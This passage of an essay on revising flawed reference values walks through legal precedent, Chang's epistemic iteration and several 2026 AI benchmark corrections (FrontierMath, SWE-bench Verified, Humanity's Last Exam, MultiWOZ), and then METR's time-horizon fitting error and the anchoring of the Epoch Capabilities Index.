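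Brandeis, however, was urging the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule a precedent he thought was wrong. An oil company had leased land that Oklahoma used to fund its schools, and the majority followed an earlier ruling under which the company's profits were exempt from federal income tax. Six years later, the Court overruled both that ruling and its decision in the oil company's case.

His argument for freezing is weaker when no one else can correct the error. He thought courts should usually leave even a serious error alone if a legislature could correct it. Legislative correction was practically impossible for errors in interpreting the US Constitution, since only two amendments had ever reversed the Court's decisions, and one of those took eighteen years of campaigning. A benchmark's maintainer is usually in the Court's position, because no higher body will correct the answer key if the maintainer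 does not. An official applying a threshold set by a legislature has a better reason to wait.

Brandeis also gave findings of fact less protection than rules of law, because a court may have had poor evidence when it made the finding, or conditions may have changed since. An answer key is a set of factual findings, so by his reasoning it should get little protection. A compute threshold is closer to a rule, and developers can plan around it even if another number would have been better.

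He did accept that the losing side cannot reopen a finished case, even if the decision was "confessedly wrong". A similar division between past and future decisions suits many reference values. When the group corrects the key, the drug company need not undo last year's purchases, but it should use the corrected scores for its next purchase.

### The case for revising

The main reason to revise early is that an entrenched error usually gets harder to correct each year. If the chemistry group tests 20 models a year, it has 20 scores to regrade after one year and 100 after five, and by then developers have withdrawn some of the models. Britain's Retail Prices Index is an extreme example. Statisticians have long known that its formula is flawed, but government bonds are still linked to it.

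This does not hold for a reference value that is going out of use. If every leading model will soon answer nearly all the questions correctly and the group plans to retire the test, a published note may be enough. It can also make sense to collect small errors and correct them together, because each revision creates another version that readers must track. The group should then set a date for the next revision, because postponed corrections may never be made.

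Developers can also exploit a known error. In the worked example, a rival model with a true accuracy of 80% that has learned half of the key's false answers scores 71%, against the new model's 63%, so the frozen key now produces the wrong ranking as well as the wrong scores. Publishing a list of the errors without correcting them makes this easier, because developers can see which false answers to teach their models.

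Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk, but some outsiders may still have access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the held-back problems. This is weak evidence either way, but a keeper can run the same check on any test if it has held back some of the solutions.

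The last argument for revising is that people lose trust in a keeper that defends a number it knows to be wrong. They may also lose trust in one that keeps changing its numbers, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger. Revision probably does less harm when the keeper explains each change and keeps the old version available, so that readers can see what changed. Readers who learn that a keeper hid an error have no such way to judge its other numbers.

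### Using a flawed standard to build a better one

A defender of freezing might ask how anyone can know that the new value is better when the old one is the only standard. The philosopher Hasok Chang found the same problem in the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers relied on the assumption that a liquid expands evenly as it warms. To test it, scientists needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. But different liquids gave different readings. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce a comparison of thermometers that all agree at 0 and 100 degrees. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

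In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for how scientists provisionally adopt an imperfect standard, investigate with it, and use what they learn to correct it. People first judged warmth by touch. They then noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt warmer, and trusted the tube because it mostly matched what they felt. Later they used the tube to correct their sense of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the tube gives a single reading.

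A problem Fahrenheit faced shows how repeating a biased measurement can remove the bias. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. According to the NYU notes, Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment. Each round reduces the temperature difference between the vessel and the mixture, and so reduces the error.

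Audits that flag the questions strong models tend to fail also rely on the flawed key, which has to be good enough to show which models are strong. This is a reason to publish and use an imperfect benchmark. If its keeper had waited for a perfect key, nobody would have had the scores that helped to find the errors.

So epistemic iteration supports keeping a standard long enough to learn from it, but not forever. Chang told psychiatrists who worried about their constantly shifting diagnostic categories that the shifts were acceptable if each built on the last. He also warns that iteration can reach a dead end, where the only option is to start again from somewhere else. If a benchmark has too many bad questions, it may be better to replace it than to fix them.

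The process can also settle on a shared mistake, as when an audit relies on models that have learned the old key's errors. Chang accepts that iteration can produce stable results that aren't true. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, thinks that measurement can get beyond mere stability when methods with different assumptions reach the same number. Jean Perrin measured the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance by studying the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured it through the electric charge on drops of oil, and their results agreed. For an answer key, experts can provide the second method by working without seeing the key or the models' responses.

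### Questions for whoever has to decide

1. **Do people use the number as a level, a difference, a ranking or a promise?** If they need only the ranking, and the error affects everyone alike, a published note may be enough.
2. **How large is the error for that use?** Compare it with the sampling error and with the distance to the nearest line that matters. If it is small beside both, record it and wait for the next scheduled revision.
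3. **Who gains from the correction, and who checked it?** If the person who reported the error benefits, look just as hard for errors in the other direction before changing anything.
4. **Can anyone recompute the old results?** If so, correct old and new together. If only some are recoverable, bridge the rest and publish the uncertainty. If none are, start a new series and make no comparisons across the break.
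5. **Who has already acted on the old number?** Let existing contracts keep the old vintage, and give notice before the new one applies to anyone else.
6. **Will more depend on the number next year than today?** If so, delay will make the correction more expensive, and uncertainty about its exact size is a poor reason to wait.

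## Correcting a benchmark and the scores already published

A keeper revising a benchmark should announce the suspected error, flag the existing scores, correct or remove the faulty questions, give the new set a version number, rescore the models and keep the old version readable. Each step involves a choice. Epoch AI's 2026 revision of FrontierMath is a good example because its changelogs record most of these choices.

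### Announcing the error and marking old scores

A benchmark's maintainers can announce an error as soon as someone suspects it, or wait for experts to confirm it. An early notice stops people from relying on bad scores in the meantime, but the first estimate of the error may be wrong, and the notice also casts doubt on sound questions.

Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate kept rising. According to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, early estimates were between 7% and 10%. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. By 12 June, after human review, the number of problems with errors was 147 of 350, or 42%.

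If Epoch AI had waited for the human reviewers, readers would have gone another month with an estimate that was at least four times too low. The notice gave no date for the corrected scores, though a date would have helped anyone deciding whether to wait for them.

A mark beside each score takes more work than a notice, but people are more likely to copy the mark along with the score. Epoch AI's page on the programming benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* has the label "Flawed" next to its name. Where the keeper knows the direction of the error, a label such as "probably too low" would be more useful, because readers could treat the score as a minimum. The keeper could also remove the scores, but that would hide the rankings, which may still be right.

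If the keeper has stored each model's result on each question, it can also publish interim scores based only on the unflagged questions. For FrontierMath in May, that would have left about 233 problems. Some 30 or more of those later proved faulty, so at least 13% of the interim set would have been faulty, compared with 42% of the full set.

### Correcting, removing or replacing questions

Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Correcting a problem preserves the benchmark's coverage, but it takes an expert's time and can introduce a new mistake. Removing one is quick, and the maintainer can recalculate old scores without rerunning any models. However, removal can change how hard the benchmark is.

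Epoch AI removed a larger share of the faulty problems in Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics, than in Tiers 1–3 (7 of 19, compared with 5 of 128), perhaps because fewer people know enough to repair research-level problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public and don't count toward scores, so each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 percentage points.

Replacing faulty questions keeps a test the same size, but models tested earlier haven't answered the new ones. Humanity's Last Exam had some of its questions replaced in spring 2025. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page explains that the developers removed questions with errors that the public had reported for a reward, along with questions that a web search easily answered, and filled some of the gaps from a reserve pool. They then finalized the exam at 2,500 questions. Models scored about the same after the changes as before.

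Benchmark keepers often combine corrections with other changes. The testing company Artificial Analysis did this with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 1.1 fixed or clarified faulty questions, dropped ones that models had mastered, removed 600 that were already public and added new ones. The test shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. These changes are reasonable, but corrections tend to raise scores and dropping easy questions lowers them, so the change in a model's score is little evidence of the effect of either. A keeper that wants to do both can first publish scores on the corrected old questions, then make the other changes.

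### Choosing a version number

Readers should be able to tell from a version number whether two scores are comparable, but benchmark maintainers don't follow a common rule. Epoch AI moved FrontierMath from version 1.1.2 to 1.1.3 for a routine software upgrade, then to 1.1.4 for a correction that changed published scores. AA-Omniscience went only from version 1 to 1.1 when it lost half its questions, although Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

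A simple rule for version numbers would be to change the first number when old and new scores are not comparable, the second when the maintainer has recomputed the old scores, and the third when no score should change. Under that rule, the FrontierMath correction in January 2026 would have produced version 1.2.0 if Epoch AI had recomputed every affected score.

Some keepers use dates instead. The main private set in the first version of FrontierMath is named frontiermath-2025-02-28-private. A date identifies the version exactly but doesn't show whether anything important changed, so it works best alongside a version number. The keeper can also make the version easy to cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page offers a ready-made citation with "(v2)" in the title.

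### Regrading stored answers and re-running models

Regrading means marking a model's stored answers again, while re-running means giving the model the question again and marking its new answer. Regrading is much cheaper, and it works even if the model is no longer available. Which to use depends on the error in the benchmark.

| Fault | What the keeper changes | What happens to old models |
|---|---|---|
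| The key has the wrong answer | The key | Regrade |
| The grading software rejects correct answers | The software | Regrade |
| The question is misworded | The wording | Re-run that question |
| The question is misworded but still has a definite answer | The key, to fit the wording | Regrade |
| The question is beyond repair | Remove it | Recalculate without it |
| The limit on models' reasoning is too low | The limit | Re-run the whole test |

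Maintainers of a programming benchmark can regrade saved code after correcting the tests. If they add a missing requirement to the instructions, they have to re-run the task.

When Epoch AI corrected Tier 4 in January 2026, it regraded the problem with the software fault, which gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. It needed to re-run only the misworded problem.

A third problem, from the public examples, was also misworded. Several models correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key gave the answer to the question its author meant to ask. Epoch AI corrected the wording and left the public scores unchanged because they were only illustrative. If those scores had mattered, it could have kept the wording and changed the key, which would have given the models credit without a re-run. That fix risks keeping a question that is much easier than the intended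 one.

Re-running a test also changes results by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter post describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through its web app and one through Epoch AI's usual software. The model solved six of the 48 problems each time, scoring 13%, but it solved eight different problems across the two runs, so it must have solved only four of them both times. If a keeper re-ran the whole test after every correction, many individual results would change for reasons unrelated to the correction. Re-running only the corrected questions avoids most of these changes.

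The keeper should re-run a corrected question whether or not the model got credit for it before, because re-running only failed questions can raise a score but not lower it. If Epoch AI had kept GPT-5 Pro's six successes from the first run and used the second run only for the problems it had failed, the score would have risen to 17% without any correction to the problems.

Stored answers can have gaps too. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, the connection failed so often on three problems that Epoch marked them wrong. Similar failures affected eight of Grok 4's 48 problems. Regrading can't recover an answer that never arrived, so a keeper that is already re-running some questions should re-run these too.

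### Re-running only the stronger models

Epoch AI re-ran the misworded problem only for models that scored above 10%. This kept costs down, since a model can use up to a million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on a single problem. Skipping the other models probably left few scores wrong, because weak models rarely solve problems this hard.

But a cutoff treats similar models differently. On a 48-problem test, a model with five correct answers is above 10% and a model with four is below it. The standard error at these scores is about 4 points, so two equally capable models can easily fall on opposite sides. Suppose each has an even chance of solving the repaired problem. The first model's expected score rises from 10.4% to 11.5%, while the second stays at 8.3% when it would have risen to 9.4% without the cutoff, so the expected gap grows from 2.1 to 3.1 points.

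The models below the cutoff are also likely to be older, so skipping them makes progress look faster than it was. The effect is small because only one problem is involved.

Skipping models below the cutoff would be riskier after a large revision. In June Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. A skipped model that could solve a quarter of them would not get credit for three correct answers, worth about 7 points on the new version. A keeper can check by re-running a few randomly chosen models from below the cutoff. If they solve none of the corrected problems, skipping the rest is reasonable, as long as the keeper marks which scores it did not update.

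### What the revision did to FrontierMath scores

Scores rose on version 2, and rankings stayed similar. Epoch AI's results had Claude Fable 5 in the lead, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On version 1, Epoch AI had recorded 38% and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are different models, so the gap reflects both the correction and real progress.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose each model does equally well on sound and repaired problems, and earned nothing on the faulty originals. About 57% of the version 1 problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, and 62% of those in Tier 4. Multiplying a version 2 score by the share for its tier gives an estimate of the version 1 score, and dividing a version 1 score by that share gives an estimate of the version 2 score.

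| Model and tiers | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 38% | up to 66% (estimate) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 19% | up to 31% (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5, Tiers 1–3 | at least 50% (estimate) | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5, Tier 4 | at least 55% (estimate) | 88% |

The estimates are limits because a model may have earned some credit on the faulty problems, in which case the correction helped it less. They also don't account for chance, which matters most for Tier 4. Even so, Claude Fable 5's lead on Tier 4 is too large for the correction to explain. The lead would be at least 57 points on version 2, compared with the 69-point gap between the two published scores.

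### Keeping the old version readable

Epoch AI's page for version 2 links to version 1, and the old pages have "(v1, old)" in their titles, so someone who finds an article quoting 38% for Gemini 3 Pro can still trace the number. People may keep quoting an old page if it stays online, but a label in the title makes that less likely than a note further down would.

Along with the scores, the keeper should save the old questions, answer key, grading software and each model's answers, because without them nobody can link scores from the two versions or check the correction. If the test is secret, the keeper can store these privately.

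A benchmark's maintainer can also keep old results but hide them by default. When Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it re-ran only key models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version. This prevents readers from mistaking a software improvement for a better model, but they have to change the settings to see the older results.

### Retiring a benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

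OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and urged other developers to stop too. The benchmark gives models real bug reports from 12 open-source software projects and uses hidden tests to check their fixes.

SWE-bench Verified was already a corrected version of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and had many unfair tests and vague instructions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500.

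Many flaws remained after that review. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI later audited, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention.

OpenAI could have repaired those tests, but it also found that models had been trained on the tasks, which repairing the tests could not undo. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some tasks.

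This is a strong case for retiring the benchmark. The best score had also risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark did little to separate leading models. OpenAI competes on the test, but it published evidence against its own model as well as models from Anthropic and Google, which weakens any suspicion that it was avoiding a bad result.

Retiring a benchmark ends a long series of scores, and the replacement may also have faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its own reviewers judged more than a quarter of that benchmark's public tasks broken. One developer also cannot retire a public benchmark for everyone. Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores under the "Flawed" label, on a page that mentions its earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. OpenAI's audit implies a rate of at least 16%.

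### Making a new subset: HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, left the 2,500-question exam in place and created a smaller one called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, they cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities and chose 1,000, half testing reasoning and half knowledge.

A subset costs less to run, and its keeper can concentrate expert attention on fewer questions. People who chart scores on the full exam can continue to do so. If a subset contained only unchanged questions, the keeper could calculate old models' scores from their stored answers. The keeper would still need to re-run those models on any questions the makers reworded.

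Choosing a subset also changes what the test measures. Artificial Analysis used only the full exam's 2,158 text questions, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions include an image. Models that can't read images receive only the text of those questions, and Artificial Analysis grades them on all 1,000. Such a model could therefore score lower on HLE-Diamond, even though the questions have fewer errors.

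The makers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a copy that they update continually. Scale Labs presents it as the version researchers can move to once errors in the original prevent models from scoring any higher. The update of 17 September 2026 made corrections and also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a score on HLE-Rolling is hard to interpret without the version's date.

A reader may now find scores from the early preview of the exam, the final 2,500 questions, the text-only portion, HLE-Rolling, HLE-Diamond, and the outside team's HLE-Verified. An article might call any of these question sets "Humanity's Last Exam".

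### When corrections branch: MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ shows what can happen when several teams correct the same benchmark. The benchmark, released in 2018, is a large collection of written conversations in which one person plays a customer and another plays an assistant who finds hotels, restaurants and trains. After each turn, the answer key records what the customer has asked for so far, such as a hotel booking for six people. A model gets credit for a turn only if it gets all 30 entries in the key right.

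The people playing the assistant filled in the key as they chatted, partly by typing freely, and they made many mistakes. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) was the first major correction. Its most common change, made 6,279 times, was from "none" to "dontcare", which means the customer had no preference. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) changed the key for 17.3% of the customers' messages, mostly by listing the different ways a conversation had expressed the same thing.

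The next teams built on different versions. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021), in *MultiWOZ 2.4*, objected that version 2.2 could never list every variant and that its incomplete lists caused new inconsistencies. They went back to version 2.1 and used the most frequent wording instead. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021) continued from version 2.2. Version 2.4 is therefore on a separate branch from 2.2 and 2.3, although a reader would expect from its number that it includes the work in both.

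The teams disagreed partly about what counted as a correct answer. Fixing a misspelled restaurant name corrects an error, but deciding whether to accept one wording or several redefines the measure. Nobody can merge the two branches without making that decision.

Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz compared the scores of two models, SUMBT and TRADE, across the versions.

| Version | SUMBT | TRADE | Gap |
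|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 48.8% | 48.6% | 0.2 points |
| 2.1 | 49.0% | 45.6% | 3.4 points |
| 2.2 | 49.7% | 46.6% | 3.1 points |
| 2.3 | 52.9% | 49.2% | 3.7 points |
| 2.4 | 61.9% | 55.1% | 6.8 points |

The two models are almost tied on the original version and almost 7 points apart on version 2.4. Version 2.4 changed only about 2% of the entries in the sections used for testing and tuning models, but those entries were spread over 41% of the turns, and a model gets no credit for a turn with even one wrong entry.

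The corrections also changed the rankings. Of the eight models that Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz tested, SOM-DST rose from fifth on version 2.1 to second on version 2.4, while SAVN fell from third to fifth. SAVN already had a way of handling variant wordings, so a cleaner answer key helped it less. Other developers had cleaned the data in their own ways before testing, which made comparisons unfair even between models tested on the same version.

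A single maintainer could have prevented much of this by deciding which corrections to accept and publishing one recommended version. If nobody has that authority, each team that corrects the benchmark can at least state which version it started from and run several existing models on every version.

### Spotting scores from different versions

A missing version is easiest to notice when the same model has two different scores on what seems to be the same test. The difference may come from something as small as the number of questions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks didn't run reliably on their systems. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score from about 72% to 76% on all 500, but the effect is usually much smaller. When Epoch AI left out 16 tasks, GPT-5 Mini's score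 changed by a tenth of a point.

Sometimes the score alone is enough to identify the benchmark version. On version 1 of FrontierMath, a model that solved every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 57%, so a score of 87% almost certainly comes from version 2.

A developer can make its model look better by comparing its score on a corrected benchmark with a rival's score on the old one. On the MultiWOZ benchmark, for example, the model SUMBT scored 61.9% on version 2.4, and another model, STAR, scored 56.4% on version 2.1. Comparing those scores puts SUMBT more than 5 points ahead, but STAR scored 73.6% on version 2.4, almost 12 points higher than SUMBT. A reader can catch this by checking when the rival's score was first published. If it was published before the revision and hasn't changed since, it probably comes from the old version.

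Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, may withdraw them before the keeper can re-run them. Leaving these models out makes the new chart start too late, while filling the gap with their old scores creates a sudden jump at the revision, as if every newer model had improved at once. To reduce such losses, a keeper should store every answer from the start and, after correcting the questions, first re-run the models closest to withdrawal. It should also test some models that developers have released for download, because it can keep copies and run them again after any later correction.

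## Revising an estimated trend when the method was wrong

Some reference values are estimates calculated from stored results. If the calculation was wrong, the keeper can redo it on the same data and correct the whole history with little work, without testing any model again. Deciding when to do this and how to label the result is harder.

The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months.

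### How METR calculates a time horizon

For most tasks, METR times several people and averages their successful attempts. Each AI model then tries each task several times. A March 2026 note from METR gives the formula for the model's chance of success:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve, as before. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On tasks a tenth as long, its odds of success are 10^0.6, or about 4 to 1 (80%), so its 80% horizon is a little over an hour.

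To find h and β, METR's software looks for the pair that maximises

fit = Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeeded, and w is a weight that stops a large family of similar tasks from dominating. The fit improves as the predicted p for each task gets closer to S.

### The penalty that flattened the curves

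Until 3 March 2026, the software maximised something else by mistake:

C × fit − β², with C set to 10

Statisticians often add a penalty like β² to stop a small dataset from producing extreme estimates. In this case the penalty was larger for steeper curves, so the fitted curves were slightly too flat.

A hypothetical example shows why this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose the data firmly establish that a strong model completes 70% of three-hour tasks and a weak one completes 30% of three-minute tasks. Each model's curve must pass through its point, but its slope can vary.

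| | Steeper curve (β = 0.7) | Flatter curve (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 10.1 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 83 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 7 seconds | 4 seconds |

METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds. A flatter curve fitted to those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Most of the evidence about a weak model comes from tasks longer than its horizon, where it usually fails, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Models in the middle have plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizons, which keeps the 50% point about the same. The 80% horizons were generally too low for all models, and METR found that the error affected earlier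 models more.

METR fixed the error by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Aigazine, a news site, had reported an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 before the fix. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower.

The error made progress look slightly too fast because it lowered the estimated time horizons of the oldest models and raised those of the newest. Going from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 to the original estimate of 14.5 hours in February 2026 takes a doubling every 4.5 months, while going to the corrected estimate of 12 hours takes one every 4.7 months.

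### New tasks and a new fit

About a month earlier, in January 2026, METR had made a larger change by releasing version 1.1 of the time horizon, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, for a total of 228. Version 1.0 had relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that faster progress called for much longer ones.

This revision changed the data, so METR had to run old models on the new tasks. It also moved the estimates further than the March fix did. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from about 9 minutes to 4. Among the models with both estimates, horizons below about an hour generally fell and longer ones rose, so no single multiplier can convert version 1.0 horizons to version 1.1 horizons.

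Lower early values and higher recent ones make the trend steeper. Under version 1.1, horizons have doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, roughly 20% faster than under version 1.0 for the same years. The original estimate of seven months came from a trend that began in 2019, so most of the difference between it and 4.3 months comes from using a more recent period rather than from the revision.

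METR publishes its estimates on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which shows versions 1.0 and 1.1 as separate series. Version 1.0 preserves the original calculations for models up to November 2025. METR made the March fix within version 1.1, without a new version number. In the page's update log, it notes that it corrected "a regularization mistake" but doesn't give the size of the change. Both 14.5 hours and 12 hours are therefore version 1.1 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

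Old numbers can also remain where readers don't expect them. In September 2026, the page's FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, without labeling it as the version 1.0 figure.

### When the correction is smaller than the uncertainty

The March fix was arguably too small to need a new version. According to Aigazine, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 6 hours to nearly 98. That interval spans about four doublings, and the correction moved the estimate by about a quarter of one. If the standard error is one doubling, combining it with the bias of 0.27 doublings gives a total error of √(1² + 0.27²), or 1.04 doublings, so the fix reduced the typical total error by only about 4%.

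Several defensible choices also matter more than the mistake did. In the March note, METR tried some of them:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Down by up to 20% |
| Treating every task over eight hours as eight hours long | Down 10–15% |
| Using a different curve for success rates | Down by up to 35% |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | Down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
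| Adjusting for errors in the human times | Down perhaps 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

METR's current method can lower a model's estimated horizon when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR, as a check, changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises a strong model's horizon, just as the penalty did.

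Most of these alternatives would lower the recent estimates, but some would raise them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The confidence interval is still a poor guide to whether a correction needs its own label. It mainly shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks. The estimates before and after the fix used the same sample, so the fix accounts for the whole difference. Estimates for different models also share much of their sampling error. In a separate note on the measure's limitations, a METR researcher says the error bars for comparing models are somewhat smaller, but still sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

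Mixing the two calculations can make the gap between models look larger than it is. The June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours 18 minutes, which is 22% below the old figure for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 6% below the corrected one. A forecasting question about whether any model will pass 14 hours could also have a different answer before and after the fix, however wide the interval is.

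The keeper of a reference value should announce larger corrections more prominently, and should change the version number or date beside a published figure whenever a correction changes that figure. Under the numbering rule suggested above for benchmarks, the new task suite would have been version 2.0, because many models have no estimate on it, and the corrected fit would have been 2.1. METR could have published a table of every model's estimate before and after the correction with almost no extra work.

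METR was right to correct the penalty immediately, because it was a mistake, and to leave alone the other choices, such as the curve, which are matters of judgement. If METR changed the curve whenever a new analysis supported a different one, the series would shift every few months, and people would suspect METR of picking the results it liked. It can save such improvements for the next task suite, when users will have to adjust to new numbers anyway.

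One candidate method is to fit all models with a single slope, β, which gave the best predictions in METR's tests on tasks left out of the fit. METR currently fits each model separately, so adding a new model never changes an older model's horizon. If METR re-estimated a shared β with each release, every earlier horizon would move a little. It could avoid this by estimating β once per version and freezing it until the next.

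### What the trend can and cannot survive

People who use the time horizon to study the pace of progress need the slope of the trend more than any one model's value. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

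Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If METR's most skilled people tended to attempt the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Most of the longer tasks also have only estimated human times, and METR's note on limitations acknowledges that a consistent bias in these estimates could distort the measure of how much progress sped up in 2025.

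In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether each doubling of a model's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the flat stretch in 2024, which may partly explain why horizons grew so quickly that year.

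Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their method predicts held-out results better than METR's. Because it also estimates the same quantity, METR could adopt it and recompute the whole series from stored data.

Refitting the trend cannot make up for missing tasks. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, and it last added a model to the page in May 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

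### What an anchor freezes

The time horizon is tied to a quantity outside AI, the hours a person needs for a task. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, has no such unit. Nguyen and Fithian explain that not having one lets the index combine very different tests but makes the result harder to interpret.

The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from all the models' benchmark scores. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all also leaves the predictions unchanged if the slope of the curve is halved. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets them by giving two anchor models fixed scores.

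A hypothetical index fixes anchor A's score at 100 and anchor B's at 120. The index's maintainer then discovers that a faulty answer key made B look weaker than it is, and re-estimates everything. For simplicity, suppose only B's estimated ability changes.

| Model | Ability before | Index before | Ability after | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Model N | 1.0 | 110 | 1.0 | 108 |
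| Anchor B | 2.0 | 120 | 2.5 | 120 |
| Model M | 3.5 | 135 | 3.5 | 128 |

Only Model B's results were wrong, yet every model's index score changes except A's and B's. Model M loses 7 points although nobody changed its results. The anchors fix two scores, but the size of a point and every other model's score can change. A keeper should therefore choose anchors that have been tested on many benchmarks and that outsiders can still run, and should publish the unscaled estimates so that readers can see when an anchor has shifted.

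Ratios of growth rates are safer to use than points because they don't depend on the scores chosen for the anchors. If the keeper gave the anchors scores of 200 and 300 instead, every gap would become five times as large, but the ratios between gaps would stay the same. Re-estimating the abilities can still change the ratios. In the example, the step from B to M was one and a half times the step from N to B before the correction, and two-thirds of it afterwards.

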